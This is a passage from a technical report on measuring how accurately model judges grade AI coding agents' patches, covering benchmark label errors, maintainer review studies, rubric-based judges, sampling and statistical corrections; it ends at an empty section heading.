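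On tasks that human audits had already classified, the two models together found 89% of the overspecified tasks and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. These were clear cases, so the models may be less accurate on doubtful ones. The models flagged 117 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (23%) and 258 of the 731 in SWE-Bench Pro (35%).

One of the flagged tasks, django-16667, is to stop a date widget from crashing when a request contains a very large year. The tests require the widget to return the exact string "0-0-0" in that case. For other invalid dates, the widget returns what the user entered. A patch that does the same for very large years fixes the crash but fails the tests.

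The top 30 submissions resolved 31% of the flagged tasks on average and 88% of the others. The models could have produced this gap by flagging hard tasks instead of unfair ones, so Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests, then reran the patches that had failed fail-to-pass tests but broken no regression tests. Each loosened test had to fail on the unrepaired code and pass on the reference patch and the patches that had passed before. Of the 2,186 rerun patches, 1,331 (61%) passed the loosened tests.

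Loosening a test lets more patches through, including wrong ones. To measure this, Aggarwal and Hu told the model to loosen one requirement in tasks that neither model had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches then passed. Of those 120 patches, 96 came from five tasks. In four of the five, the patches the researchers inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one, so they were probably wrong. When the model was allowed to leave tests unchanged, it did so for all the unflagged tasks. But it was one of the two models that had done the flagging, so this result partly repeats its earlier verdict. The 61% is best read as an upper limit on the share of correct patches.

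Even so, it implies that many negative labels for strong agents may be wrong. The top 30 submissions had 2,434 failed patches on the flagged tasks and, judging by their average results, about 1,400 on the rest. If all 1,331 patches that passed the loosened tests were correct, about 35% of these agents' negative labels would be wrong. The share is probably smaller for weak agents, because they also fail many tasks with fair tests.

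### What label errors do to a judge's score

Suppose 100 patches pass the hidden tests, but 10 of them are wrong. A perfect judge accepts the 90 correct patches and rejects the other 10. Because the labels come from the tests, those 10 rejections count as mistakes, and the judge's measured false rejection rate is 10%. A judge that repeats the tests' verdicts accepts all 100 patches, including the 10 wrong ones, and its measured false rejection rate is 0%.

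The table adds two more realistic judges. Both reject 9 of the 90 correct patches. The independent judge catches most of the wrong patches, but the other misses nearly all of them because it overlooks the same errors as the tests.

| Judge | Correct patches accepted (of 90) | Wrong patches accepted (of 10) | Actual mistakes | Measured false rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 90 | 0 | 0 | 10% |
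| Repeats the tests | 90 | 10 | 10 | 0% |
| Independent | 81 | 2 | 11 | 17% |
| Shares the tests' blind spots | 81 | 9 | 18 | 10% |

The judge with 18 mistakes gets the same score as the perfect one, and the independent judge scores clearly worse than both, so a team that used this score to choose a judge would choose badly. The 10% rate of wrong patches is also well below the 20% and 26.8% found in searches for weak tests.

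Wrong negative labels raise the measured false acceptance rate. If 20 of 100 patches that fail the tests are correct, a perfect judge accepts those 20 and appears to have a false acceptance rate of 20%.

A short calculation combines the two effects. Let *a* be the share of test-passing patches that are wrong and *b* the share of test-failing patches that are correct. Let *s* be the share of truly correct patches that the judge accepts, and *f* the share of truly wrong ones. Assume for now that the judge treats a wrong patch the same way whether or not it passed the tests, and likewise a correct one. The judge then accepts a share (1 − *a*)*s* + *af* of the patches with positive labels and *bs* + (1 − *b*)*f* of those with negative labels. The Youden index is the acceptance rate on correct patches minus the false acceptance rate, so its measured value *J* is

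$$J_{\text{measured}} = \left[(1-a)s + af\right] - \left[bs + (1-b)f\right] = (1-a-b)(s-f)$$

Label errors multiply the true index, *s* − *f*, by 1 − *a* − *b*. If *a* is 10% and *b* is 20%, a perfect judge scores 0.7 instead of 1, and its AUC falls to 1 − (*a* + *b*)/2, or 85%. Zeng and colleagues' verifier reached 81.0% on SWE-bench Verified, which would be close to the highest score an independent judge could get with label errors of this size.

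Under the same assumption, the multiplier is equal for all judges tested on the same patches, so their order by Youden index stays correct. The order becomes unreliable when only some judges make the same mistakes as the tests. A judge trained on test results can pick up these mistakes because it learns from wrong labels as well as right ones. A judge that sees the reference patch may treat its incidental details as requirements, and a judge may also remember the patch from training. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

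Label errors probably explain some but not all of the high false acceptance rates that Li measured on SWE-bench Verified, where two of the three judges had medians of about 66%. If 35% of Li's negative labels were wrong, the upper estimate for the strongest agents, and a judge accepted every correct patch among them, it would still have to accept nearly half of the truly wrong patches to reach 66% overall.

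### Repairing the labels, dropping tasks or asking reviewers

Stronger tests can fix labels that wrongly mark a patch as correct. Yu and colleagues paid an average of $1.60 per task for model calls, or about $800 for a benchmark of 500 tasks. Running the patches on the new tests took 300 hours on cloud servers, and two people had to review the discrepancies. The main risk is that a new test is itself overspecified, so it helps to try each one on several correct patches that differ from the reference patch.

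Loosening tests that are too narrow corrects labels that wrongly mark patches as failures. Aggarwal and Hu needed 110 model calls for 108 tasks and got usable tests for 93 of them. But their checks could not stop a test from becoming too loose. In one pylint task, the loosened test accepts any absolute path that contains the name "pylint", so a patch that returns the wrong path `/tmp/pylint` would pass. *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* made similar repairs to publicly reported problem tasks. Aggarwal and Hu report that it revised 102 tasks, 75 of them because the tests were too narrow.

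Anyone who changes the tests should try them on patches known to be wrong as well as patches known to be right. Tuzikov did this for a robot-software benchmark that grades patches by driving a simulated robot. He wrote 11 counterfeit patches that each hid a failure without fixing its cause, and 5 correct patches that differed from the reference. The grading rule accepted all 16, so testing it only on the correct patches would have made it look perfect. A stricter statistical rule rejected 4 of the counterfeits and none of the correct patches. An even stricter version rejected 7 counterfeits and one correct patch.

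Dropping suspect tasks takes almost no work once they have been identified, and it avoids arguments about how to repair them. But it leaves a smaller and easier test set. Removing the 117 flagged tasks would leave 383 in SWE-bench Verified, but it would also remove almost two thirds of the top 30 submissions' failed patches. Testing a judge requires wrong patches, and those removed may include the hardest ones to judge. Earlier screening seems to have had a similar effect. Martinez and Franch (2026), in *What's in a Benchmark?*, found that the median entry resolved 46.6% of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified and 32% on Lite, and they suggest that removing very hard or unsolvable tasks may explain the difference. This is weak evidence, because the two leaderboards also have different entrants.

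Human review can correct both kinds of label but needs the most labour. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified took at least 828 individual reviews for 138 tasks, and the audit of SWE-Bench Pro took about 1,430 for 286. Reviewers in both audits assessed tasks, and one decision about a task can determine many labels. Reviewing individual patches takes longer because each of the 30 submissions may have solved the task differently.

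Reviewing only the patches on which a judge and the tests disagree takes less work than reviewing every patch, but it favours judges that repeat the tests' mistakes. In the example with 100 patches, the perfect judge disagrees with the tests ten times. Reviewers would check those ten patches, find that the judge was right each time and correct its false rejection rate to 0%. The judge that repeats the tests never disagrees with them, so reviewers would check none of its patches and its ten false acceptances would stay hidden. A fairer procedure is to pool the disputed patches from all the judges, correct the labels and then score every judge again on the same set. This still misses any patch that the tests and all the judges get wrong, so reviewers also need to check a random sample of the patches on which the tests and judges all agree.

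## Labels from human reviewers

Human reviewers usually label a patch by whether the project should merge it. They may reject a patch that passes every test because it duplicates an existing function, changes unrelated behaviour or will be hard to maintain. Maintainers, who decide what enters a project, are the best-placed reviewers, but they have little time to spare. *Navigating Open Source Software Development in the Generative AI Era* (Carter, 2026) reports that 64% of surveyed maintainers from large projects said AI-assisted contributions had lengthened their review cycles.

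Maintainers already accept and reject thousands of agents' pull requests, and reusing those decisions as labels would take almost no extra work. But maintainers also close pull requests for reasons unrelated to the patch. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) examined the comments, test results and commits of 353 rejected pull requests. Only 35.7% showed a clear failure by the agent. Maintainers had closed another 31.2% for workflow reasons, such as duplication or inactivity, and the remaining 33.1% had no visible reason for rejection.

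The share of rejections that were clear failures also differed between agents, at 47.8% for OpenAI Codex and 24.2% for Devin, so comparing the agents by rejections alone would make Devin's patches look worse than they were. Merged pull requests are also imperfect positive labels. In 15.4% of the 364 that Peralta and colleagues examined, a reviewer had given feedback that led to revisions or had changed the code directly.

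### Maintainers review patches that passed the tests

METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, collected labels specifically for this purpose. It asked four active maintainers to review 296 AI-written pull requests for 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Two of the maintainers worked on scikit-learn, one on the documentation generator Sphinx and one on the testing framework pytest. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

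To keep the work close to ordinary code review, METR uploaded the patches to private copies of the repositories on GitHub. It removed leftover debugging files and did not tell the maintainers where each patch came from. The maintainers either accepted a patch or requested changes. If they requested changes, they said whether the main reason was that the patch did not work, that it broke other code, or that its code quality was poor. They also estimated how close the patch was to being mergeable, from 0 to 100%. METR told them to ignore missing tests, because the agents' instructions had not called for proper ones.

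METR then compared how often each model's patches passed the hidden tests with how often maintainers would also merge them. It counted every patch that failed the tests as rejected. On average, the merge rate was 34.9 percentage points below the pass rate, or 24.2 points after a correction for inconsistent reviewing. Even with the correction, roughly half of the patches that passed the tests were not fit to merge. The corrected gap was 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest.

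The reasons for rejection varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without properly fixing the issue. Claude Opus 4 failed the tests less often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of the additional passing patches had poor code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality. GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models in this respect. A judge that detects broken behaviour but overlooks poor style could therefore do well on one model's patches and badly on another's.

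### Correcting for inconsistent reviewers

METR also gave the maintainers 47 of the original human-written patches, which the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. On average, they rated these patches about 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of their objections were probably minor. Some of their rejections of AI-written patches must also reflect strictness or inconsistency.

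METR corrects for this by dividing each merge rate by 0.68. Its two published gaps imply that about 58% of the AI-written patches passed the tests and that maintainers accepted about 23%, a difference of 35 points. The corrected merge rate is

$$\frac{23\%}{0.68} \approx 34\%$$

and the gap shrinks to 58 − 34 = 24 points. The pass rate needs no correction because all the original patches pass the tests.

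The division is appropriate only if maintainers turn down good AI-written patches as often as they turned down the original ones. They may have recognised some originals, since that code is already in the project. If this made them more lenient, 68% is too high and the corrected gap is too large. The baseline is also imprecise because it comes from only 47 patches. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 55% to 80%, which would put the corrected gap between about 16 and 29 points. METR's standard error of 2.7 points does not include this uncertainty.

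The correction adjusts an overall rate but does not identify which rejections were mistaken, so a judge tested on these patches is still scored against the incorrect labels. Finding those labels requires several reviewers per patch. METR divided the scikit-learn patches between two maintainers, so its results do not show how often they would have agreed.

### Limits of the study, and newer agents

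The maintainers reviewed the patches without continuous integration, the automatic tests and style checks that normally run on a pull request. METR told them instead that the patches had passed an automated grader, which may have made them less suspicious of faulty behaviour. The agents had one attempt each, whereas a human contributor can revise a patch after feedback. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code, and it suspects that better prompting would solve many of the quality problems.

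Maintainers reviewed only 31 patches that had failed the tests, and METR did not choose these at random. The patches covered 27 issues, and on one issue the tests had rejected a valid patch. That rate is lower than the upper estimate from Aggarwal and Hu's results, which is that about 35% of strong agents' negative labels were wrong. But one in 27 is compatible with a true rate as high as 19%, and the count may be too low because a maintainer may reject a working patch for its style.

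The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and the results don't help much in predicting how later models would do. The corrected gap grew by 9.6 points a year, but METR considers this weak evidence. When METR included only models that had been the best available at release, the estimate fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

No study seems to have repeated METR's review with agents from 2026. The closest is FrontierCode, a benchmark by Cognition, the company behind Devin. Maintainers spend more than 40 hours per task writing and refining the criteria for a mergeable patch (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). Tests, scripts and model judges then apply the criteria, so maintainers do not review each patch. A patch that fails any essential criterion scores zero, and other patches receive a weighted score.

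In Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%. These scores suggest that newer agents still have trouble writing patches that are fit to merge, but they are not merge rates, and the tasks differ from METR's. The scores also come from a company with its own coding agent. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an outside description of the previous version, carries the rating "Not enough info".

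*Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, 2026) used two automatic code analysis tools instead of human reviewers. It compared Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Sonnet 4 on 71 tasks that both had solved, and two DeepSeek models on 56. Neither comparison showed a significant difference in code quality. However, most of the differences measured by one tool were exactly zero, so the tools may not detect much of what a maintainer would object to.

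### Measuring agreement beyond chance

Two reviewers who both accept nearly everything will agree most of the time, even if they pay no attention to the patches. Suppose each accepts 90 of 100 patches at random. On average they will both accept 81 and both reject 1, which is 82% agreement. Cohen's kappa removes the agreement that chance would produce. If *p*ₒ is the observed share of agreement and *p*ₑ the share expected from how often each reviewer accepts, then

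$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

For the two careless reviewers, kappa is (0.82 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0. If the reviewers instead each accept half of the patches and agree on 80%, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.6. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1. Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to three or more reviewers.

Kappa depends on the proportion of good and bad patches, so values from different datasets are hard to compare without the acceptance rates. It also measures only whether reviewers agree, so two reviewers who misunderstand an issue in the same way will have a high kappa and wrong labels.

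### A rubric that people edit

Reviewers often disagree because they have different requirements in mind. Researchers at Google tested this in *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation*. For each of five bugs, three of them each wrote a rubric, a list of what a valid patch must do. They then judged the same 52 patches, each using their own rubrics, and Fleiss's kappa was only 0.31. When a researcher judged the patches again using a colleague's rubrics, kappa between their first and second verdicts was 0.35 to 0.49. Two researchers using the same rubrics agreed more, with a kappa of 0.53 to 0.84.

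The researchers then built a process for producing shared rubrics. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafts each rubric from the bug report and the reference patch. Each draft covers the cause of the bug and the requirements for a fix, with examples of acceptable and unacceptable solutions. One developer edits the draft and records the reasons, and another checks the edits. The developers changed 44 of 50 drafts, mostly by deleting text. In 31 rubrics they removed unnecessary constraints, such as a rule that changes must be minimal, and in 10 they loosened requirements that fitted only the reference patch.

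A model judge receives the bug report, the candidate patch and the edited rubric, then labels the patch valid or invalid and gives a justification. The researchers tested it on 115 patches for 48 bugs. Every patch had passed the test that exposed its bug. Three researchers first labelled every patch independently, using the same rubrics and without seeing the judge's output. All three agreed on 81 patches, and they settled the other 34 by discussion. The table compares the judge's labels with the final labels, and the figures for the disputed patches can be calculated by subtraction.

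| Patches | Judge matched final label | Cohen's kappa | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 90 of 115 | 0.57 | 31% (22 of 71) | 7% (3 of 44) |
| Unanimous | 71 of 81 | 0.75 | 17% (8 of 46) | 6% (2 of 35) |
| Disputed | 19 of 34 | 0.22 | 56% (14 of 25) | 11% (1 of 9) |

The judge did well where people had agreed from the start but only slightly better than chance where they had not. It also accepted bad patches far more often than it rejected good ones, as Li's judges did on SWE-bench Verified.

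Human editing of the rubrics mainly prevented false rejections. With the unedited draft rubrics, the judge rejected 34% of the valid patches and kappa fell to 0.38. With the reference patch in place of a rubric, it rejected 16% and kappa was 0.39. Editing did not reduce false acceptances. The published precision and recall imply a false acceptance rate of about 27% with the drafts, slightly below the 31% with the edited rubrics.

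The reviewers and the judge used the same rubrics, so their agreement shows how well the judge applied the requirements but is little evidence that the requirements were right. The reviewers were also authors on the paper and had not written the original code. All the patches came from one repair agent working on Google's internal code, and nearly all the bugs were in C++, so the results may not apply to other projects.

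### From pass@k to valid@k

The Google researchers use the distinction between passing and valid patches to measure repair agents as well. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a bug passes the tests. Valid@k is the chance that at least one attempt both passes the tests and correctly fixes the bug by a reviewer's standard. For a bug with *n* attempts, of which *c* succeed, the usual estimate of either measure is

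$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

and the benchmark score is the average over all bugs. If 10 of 20 attempts pass the tests but only 2 are valid, pass@5 is 98% and valid@5 is 45%.

The Google researchers generated 20 patches for each of 50 bugs. Of the 1,000 patches, 504 passed the tests, but the model judge labeled 219 of these invalid. Pass@1 was therefore 50.4%, and the judge's estimate of valid@1 was 28.5%. With 20 attempts per bug, pass@20 was 96% and the judge's estimate of valid@20 was 80%. The gap narrows because a bug counts towards valid@20 if any of its 20 patches is valid, although someone still has to identify the valid patch.

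Human labels would probably have given a lower valid@1, because the judge accepts too many invalid patches. If its error rates on the 115 patches also apply to the 504, the corrected valid@1 is about 21%.

### Correctness and local taste

Lu and colleagues argue that fitness to merge is the right target because agents now often write correct code, so the remaining question is whether it is good. METR's results support using this target, since many rejected patches had real faults and minor objections explain only part of the gap. When METR counted a patch as good enough if the maintainer rated it at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, the uncorrected gap fell from 34.9 to 23.8 points, about two thirds of its original size.

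But a merge decision also depends on the project's own preferences. In one FrontierCode task, the agent had to add a function called `LOG_WARNING()` and use it for all warnings in a C++ project. For multi-line warnings, Claude Opus 4.8 called the function for the first line and wrote the rest directly to the error stream. The output was the same, but a blocking criterion required the whole message to go through `LOG_WARNING()`. Lu and colleagues defend this criterion, arguing that a later change to the function could separate the first line from the rest. Their argument is reasonable, but it concerns future maintenance, and a judge that assesses only correctness would be right to accept the patch.

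Rubrics can also mix the two. In 60.6% of the Google judge's rejections, the main reason was that the patch violated a specific requirement, often one about style or design, and some of these patches may have fixed the bug. The differences between METR's repositories are also hard to interpret. Pytest had only one reviewer, so its 43.1-point gap could come from the patches, the project's standards or that reviewer's strictness.

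The maintainers' past decisions are also an imperfect standard. For 80% of FrontierCode 2.0 tasks, Cognition uses a reference solution that differs from the merged pull request, because its audits often found overlooked edge cases in the merged code.

If a judge will help decide which patches a particular project merges, the right label is whether a patch is fit to merge, as assessed by that project's own maintainers. This is a poor label to use alone when comparing judges across projects, because a low score could mean that a judge misses bugs or only that it doesn't know a project's conventions. Reviewers can avoid this ambiguity by recording separately whether the patch works and whether they would merge it.

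### A labelling protocol

Reviewers need the issue, the complete repository at its base commit, the candidate patch and a way to run the code. They should also have the project's usual build, style checks and existing tests, which METR's maintainers had to work without. They should not see the hidden test results or the judge's verdict, because either could influence their labels.

Before the main round, one person drafts a rubric for each task and another checks it. As with changed tests, it helps to try the rubric on known good and bad patches. Lu and colleagues have the rubric's author write a deliberately bad solution and a valid one that differs from the reference.

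Reviewers should not know which agent wrote a patch, or whether a person did. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Vanderose, 2026) found that maintainers' reasons for flagging low-quality AI contributions ranged from build failures to "looks AI to me". Removing names and debugging files helps hide the source, but the style of the code may still reveal it. Asking reviewers to guess the source after each verdict would show how well the blinding worked.

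Reviewers should see patches for the same issue in separate rounds. METR did this and found no sign that reviewers became stricter or more lenient when they saw an issue again. Each round should include some merged human patches, to check how strict the reviewers are, and a random sample of patches that failed the tests. METR's study had no such sample of failed patches.

For each patch, the reviewer answers three questions:

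- Does the patch fix the issue without breaking anything else?
- Would you merge it as it stands?
- If not, what is the main reason?

Reviewers need different questions when they label single steps of a trajectory. For patches, giving reviewers an "unclear" option is better than forcing them to guess. Peralta and colleagues used an "unknown" category when they could not determine from the evidence why a pull request had been closed.

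Two people should independently label every patch, or at least a random subset if time is short. Kappa must be calculated from these first labels, because discussion removes the disagreement it is meant to measure. They then discuss each disagreement, citing the rubric or a concrete input that makes the patch fail. If they still disagree, a third reviewer decides or the patch remains unclear. If a discussion reveals a fault in the rubric, both reviewers should apply the corrected version to every patch for that task.

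The reviewers' original labels should be kept after disagreements are settled, so that the judge's error rates can be reported both for all patches and for those the reviewers agreed on, along with the number of disputed patches. Leaving out the disputed patches would have lowered the Google judge's false acceptance rate from 31% to 17%, but a judge in use will have to evaluate such patches too.

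## Choosing the test cases and the measures

A judge's measured accuracy depends on the patches in the test as well as on the judge. The same judge can be right 75% of the time on one sample and 84% on another, even if its error rates on correct patches and on wrong patches are the same in both. A test therefore needs both suitable cases and measures that separate the judge's errors from the effects of the sample's make-up.

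### Finding enough failed patches

Measuring the false acceptance rate requires many failed patches, and leading agents now produce very few on the most widely used benchmark. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists scores of 97.0% for Claude Opus 5, 96.4% for DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 and 96.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which correspond to 15, 18 and 19 failures in 500 tasks. If a judge accepts 6 of 15 wrong patches, its measured false acceptance rate is 40%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 20% to 64%. Narrowing that interval to within five percentage points either side of the estimate would require about 370 failures on different tasks. Some of the 15 failures may also be correct patches that failed an overspecified test.

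Older and smaller models still produce failures that can serve as test cases. On the same leaderboard, GPT-5 Mini failed 196 tasks and Mistral Large 3 failed 293. But their mistakes may be easier to spot than a leading agent's, so a judge tested only on them could seem more accurate than it will be in use.

Harder benchmarks also yield failures from strong agents. For *SWEPatchTest*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) drew on SWE-Bench Pro, SWE-bench Multilingual and DeepSWE (the benchmark, not the DeepSWE Verifier) and collected 27,749 correct and 54,830 incorrect patches for 619 tasks, an average of 45 and 89 per task. They built the collection to evaluate tests written by agents, but it would also suit other judges.

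They first removed tasks whose official tests were weak or tied to one implementation, using a language model and then a manual review. Next they removed tasks for which a panel of agents consistently wrote a test that failed on the original code and passed on the reference patch. They then reran the official tests on every patch and discarded near-duplicate patches within each task. Because the second filter removes easy tasks, a judge's error rates may be higher on this collection than on ordinary work.

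### Several agents, new tasks and believable mistakes

Patches should come from several agents, because a judge may learn one agent's habits instead of what makes a patch correct. In *Scalable Supervision for Software Agents via Patch Reasoning*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a verifier on patches from one agent and tested it on patches from four others, none with the same setup as the first. The test set had 1,340 patches, four for each of 335 issues.

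The tasks should also be new to the judge. A judge trained on patches to Django may do well on other Django issues because it has learned the project, so a test of general ability needs repositories absent from the training data. Lu, Wang and colleagues used separate repositories for training and evaluation when they trained a model to write tests. A judge that is only prompted also needs separate tasks, since its developers adjust the prompt after seeing its mistakes. Li tried out prompts on 40 tasks and then tested the judges on 250 others.

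A judge that can search the repository may find the answer there, so the verifiers in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* worked on a snapshot from before the fix, with no access to the hidden tests, the reference patch or the project's history.

The wrong patches in a test set should be ones that somebody might accept. A judge can reject an empty patch without understanding the issue, and every such case lowers its false acceptance rate. Xu and colleagues removed all empty patches. Leaving out patches that don't apply or compile also makes sense if the system in which the judge will work already filters them out.

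*CL4SE* (2026) collects 2,274 Java patches that all look plausible, 1,105 of them correct and 1,169 wrong. It treats patches as duplicates if they differ only in comments and white space. To even out the two classes, it adds patches by the projects' developers to the correct ones. A judge that recognises human-written code could therefore get some of these cases right without checking whether the code works.

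### Balanced and natural samples

A balanced sample has about as many correct patches as wrong ones. Xu and colleagues got close to this by choosing agents that resolved around half of their tasks. A natural sample, such as Li's sample of patches by 35 agents, keeps the proportions of correct and wrong patches that the agents produced.

For a fixed number of labels, a balanced sample is better for measuring both error rates. Among 200 patches from an agent that resolves 95% of its tasks, only about ten are wrong, while a balanced sample of 200 has 100 wrong patches. But the accuracy and precision measured on a balanced sample don't apply to an agent with a different solve rate. A natural sample gives these figures directly, but only for the agents in it.

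Balancing the number of correct and wrong patches does not bias the two error rates if researchers choose the patches in each class at random, but the rates will be biased if they choose by difficulty, for example by keeping only wrong patches that fooled an earlier judge.

The number of patches per task also affects the measured error rate. Suppose a judge accepts 80 of 100 wrong patches for one task and 1 of 10 for another. The pooled false acceptance rate is 81 out of 110, or 74%, but the average of the two tasks' rates is 45%. Lu, Wang and colleagues average over tasks so that a task with many patches does not dominate the result.

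### Measures for yes-or-no verdicts

The table shows the expected verdicts of a hypothetical judge on 1,000 patches from each of three agents. The judge accepts 90% of correct patches and 40% of wrong ones. Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that match the label, and precision is the share of accepted patches that are correct.

| | Agent resolves 50% | Agent resolves 80% | Agent resolves 97% |
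|---|---|---|---|
| Correct patches accepted | 450 | 720 | 873 |
| Correct patches rejected | 50 | 80 | 97 |
| Wrong patches accepted | 200 | 80 | 12 |
| Wrong patches rejected | 300 | 120 | 18 |
| **Accuracy** | 75% | 84% | 89% |
| **Precision** | 69% | 90% | 99% |
| **Accuracy of accepting everything** | 50% | 80% | 97% |
| **Youden index** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Accuracy and precision both rise with the agent's solve rate, even if the judge does not improve. At a solve rate of 80%, accepting every patch would give 80% accuracy, four points less than the judge. At 97%, accepting every patch is eight points more accurate than the judge. An accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the share of correct patches in the sample.

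The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and the acceptance rate on correct patches, has the same weakness. At a solve rate of 80%, the judge has an F1 of 90%, while accepting every patch would score 89%. Lu, Wang and colleagues use the name F1 for a different measure, the harmonic mean of the acceptance rate on correct patches and the rejection rate on wrong ones.

The Youden index, the acceptance rate for correct patches minus the rate for incorrect ones, stays at 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 for all three agents. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that accepts everything, rejects everything or guesses at random scores 0, whatever the agent's solve rate.

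The index gives both error rates equal weight, which may not suit how the judge is used. A judge that accepts 60% of correct patches and 10% of wrong ones also scores 0.5, but it would be safer for deciding what to merge. Both error rates should therefore appear next to the index. In *SWEPatchTest*, the tests written by GPT-5.6 Sol rejected 88.6% of wrong patches, more than any other agent's, but accepted only 50.2% of correct ones. Claude Opus 4.8's tests were more balanced, rejecting 74.1% of wrong patches and accepting 76.5% of correct ones.

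Judges sometimes return no usable verdict, and dropping these cases can inflate a judge's score if they are the hardest ones. Li asked the judge once more and counted a second failure as a rejection. Lu, Wang and colleagues counted a missing result as neither an acceptance nor a rejection but kept the patch in the denominator, so it could not raise either score.

### Measures for scores

For a judge that returns a score, the AUC is the share of all pairs of one correct and one wrong patch in which the correct patch scores higher, with ties counting as half. If three correct patches score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 and two wrong ones score 0.8 and 0.3, the correct patch scores higher in four of the six pairs, so the AUC is 67%. The AUC requires no threshold and does not depend on the proportion of correct patches. For a yes-or-no judge, it equals (1 + *J*)/2, where *J* is the Youden index, so the judge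 in the table has an AUC of 75%.

Calibration error measures whether a score can be read as a probability. The usual version, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts the *n* patches into *M* groups by score, often ten. For each group *B*ₘ, it compares the average score, conf(*B*ₘ), with the share of patches that are correct, acc(*B*ₘ):

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

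Suppose a judge's scores average 0.9 on 60 patches, of which 70% are correct, and 0.2 on another 40, of which 25% are correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.14.

A low ECE does not make a judge useful. If an agent resolves 80% of its tasks, a judge that gives every patch a score of 0.8 has an ECE of 0 and an AUC of 50%.

A judge can have a low ECE and a high AUC yet be unable to tell a correct patch from a wrong one for the same task. Suppose agents resolve half of the tasks 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. A judge could recognise the easy tasks from the issue text and give every patch 0.9 on an easy task and 0.1 on a hard one. Its ECE would be 0 and its AUC 90%. A second AUC, computed only from pairs of patches for the same task, would reveal the problem because it would be 50%.

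### Estimating an agent's solve rate from the verdicts

The share of patches a judge accepts is usually a biased estimate of the agent's solve rate, but the two error rates make it possible to correct it. Let *θ* be the true solve rate, *s* the acceptance rate on correct patches and *f* the false acceptance rate. The judged rate *q* is then

$$q = s\theta + f(1-\theta) = f + (s-f)\theta$$

and solving for *θ* gives

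$$\theta = \frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

The denominator is the Youden index. This formula, the Rogan–Gladen correction, was developed in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is using an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges.

For the first agent in the table, the judge accepts 650 of 1,000 patches, so the estimated solve rate is (0.65 − 0.40)/0.50 = 0.50. For the second, it accepts 800, so the estimate is (0.80 − 0.40)/0.50 = 0.80. Both estimates match the true solve rates.

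The second agent's judged rate was already right before the correction, because 80 false acceptances offset 80 false rejections. Lee and colleagues show that the errors cancel at only one solve rate, *f*/(1 − *s* + *f*), which for this judge is 80%. For the agent that resolves 97%, the judged rate would be only 88.5%.

In practice, *s* and *f* are estimated from a labelled sample, and the correction magnifies any errors in them. If the sample gave an *f* of 45% instead of the true 40%, the first agent's corrected rate would be 44% instead of 50%. For a judge that accepts 90% of correct patches and 70% of wrong ones, the same five-point error would lower the corrected rate from 50% to 33%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when the Youden index is small. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that no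 correction is possible when the judge is no better than guessing.

Lee and colleagues give an approximate variance for the corrected rate. With *n* judged patches and a labelled sample of *m*₀ wrong and *m*₁ correct ones, it is

$$\text{Var}(\hat\theta) = \frac{\dfrac{q(1-q)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\dfrac{f(1-f)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\dfrac{s(1-s)}{m_1}}{(s-f)^2}$$

Suppose the judge in the table evaluates 500 patches from the first agent, and its error rates are estimated from 100 correct and 100 wrong patches. The 95% confidence interval is then about 14 points either side of 50%. Labelling 200 of the agent's patches, chosen at random, and ignoring the judge would give an interval of only 7 points either side. Judging more patches would not narrow the judge's interval to 7 points, because the uncertainty in *s* and *f* alone contributes 11 points.

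A better judge makes the correction worthwhile. If the judge accepted 95% of correct patches and 5% of wrong ones, the interval would be 6 points either side with 500 judged patches and could shrink to about 3 with many more. Reusing the labelled sample for other agents would also save work, but this is valid only if the judge's error rates are the same for those agents.

The best mix of labels for this purpose depends on the agent's solve rate. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling about ten patches of each kind first, then using the resulting error rates to decide how to divide the remaining labels. For the judge in the table, the variance is lowest when about 62% of the labels go to wrong patches at a solve rate of 50%, but 29% at a solve rate of 80%. A sample designed to correct a strong agent's solve rate may therefore contain too few wrong patches to measure the false acceptance rate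 well.

### The selection test

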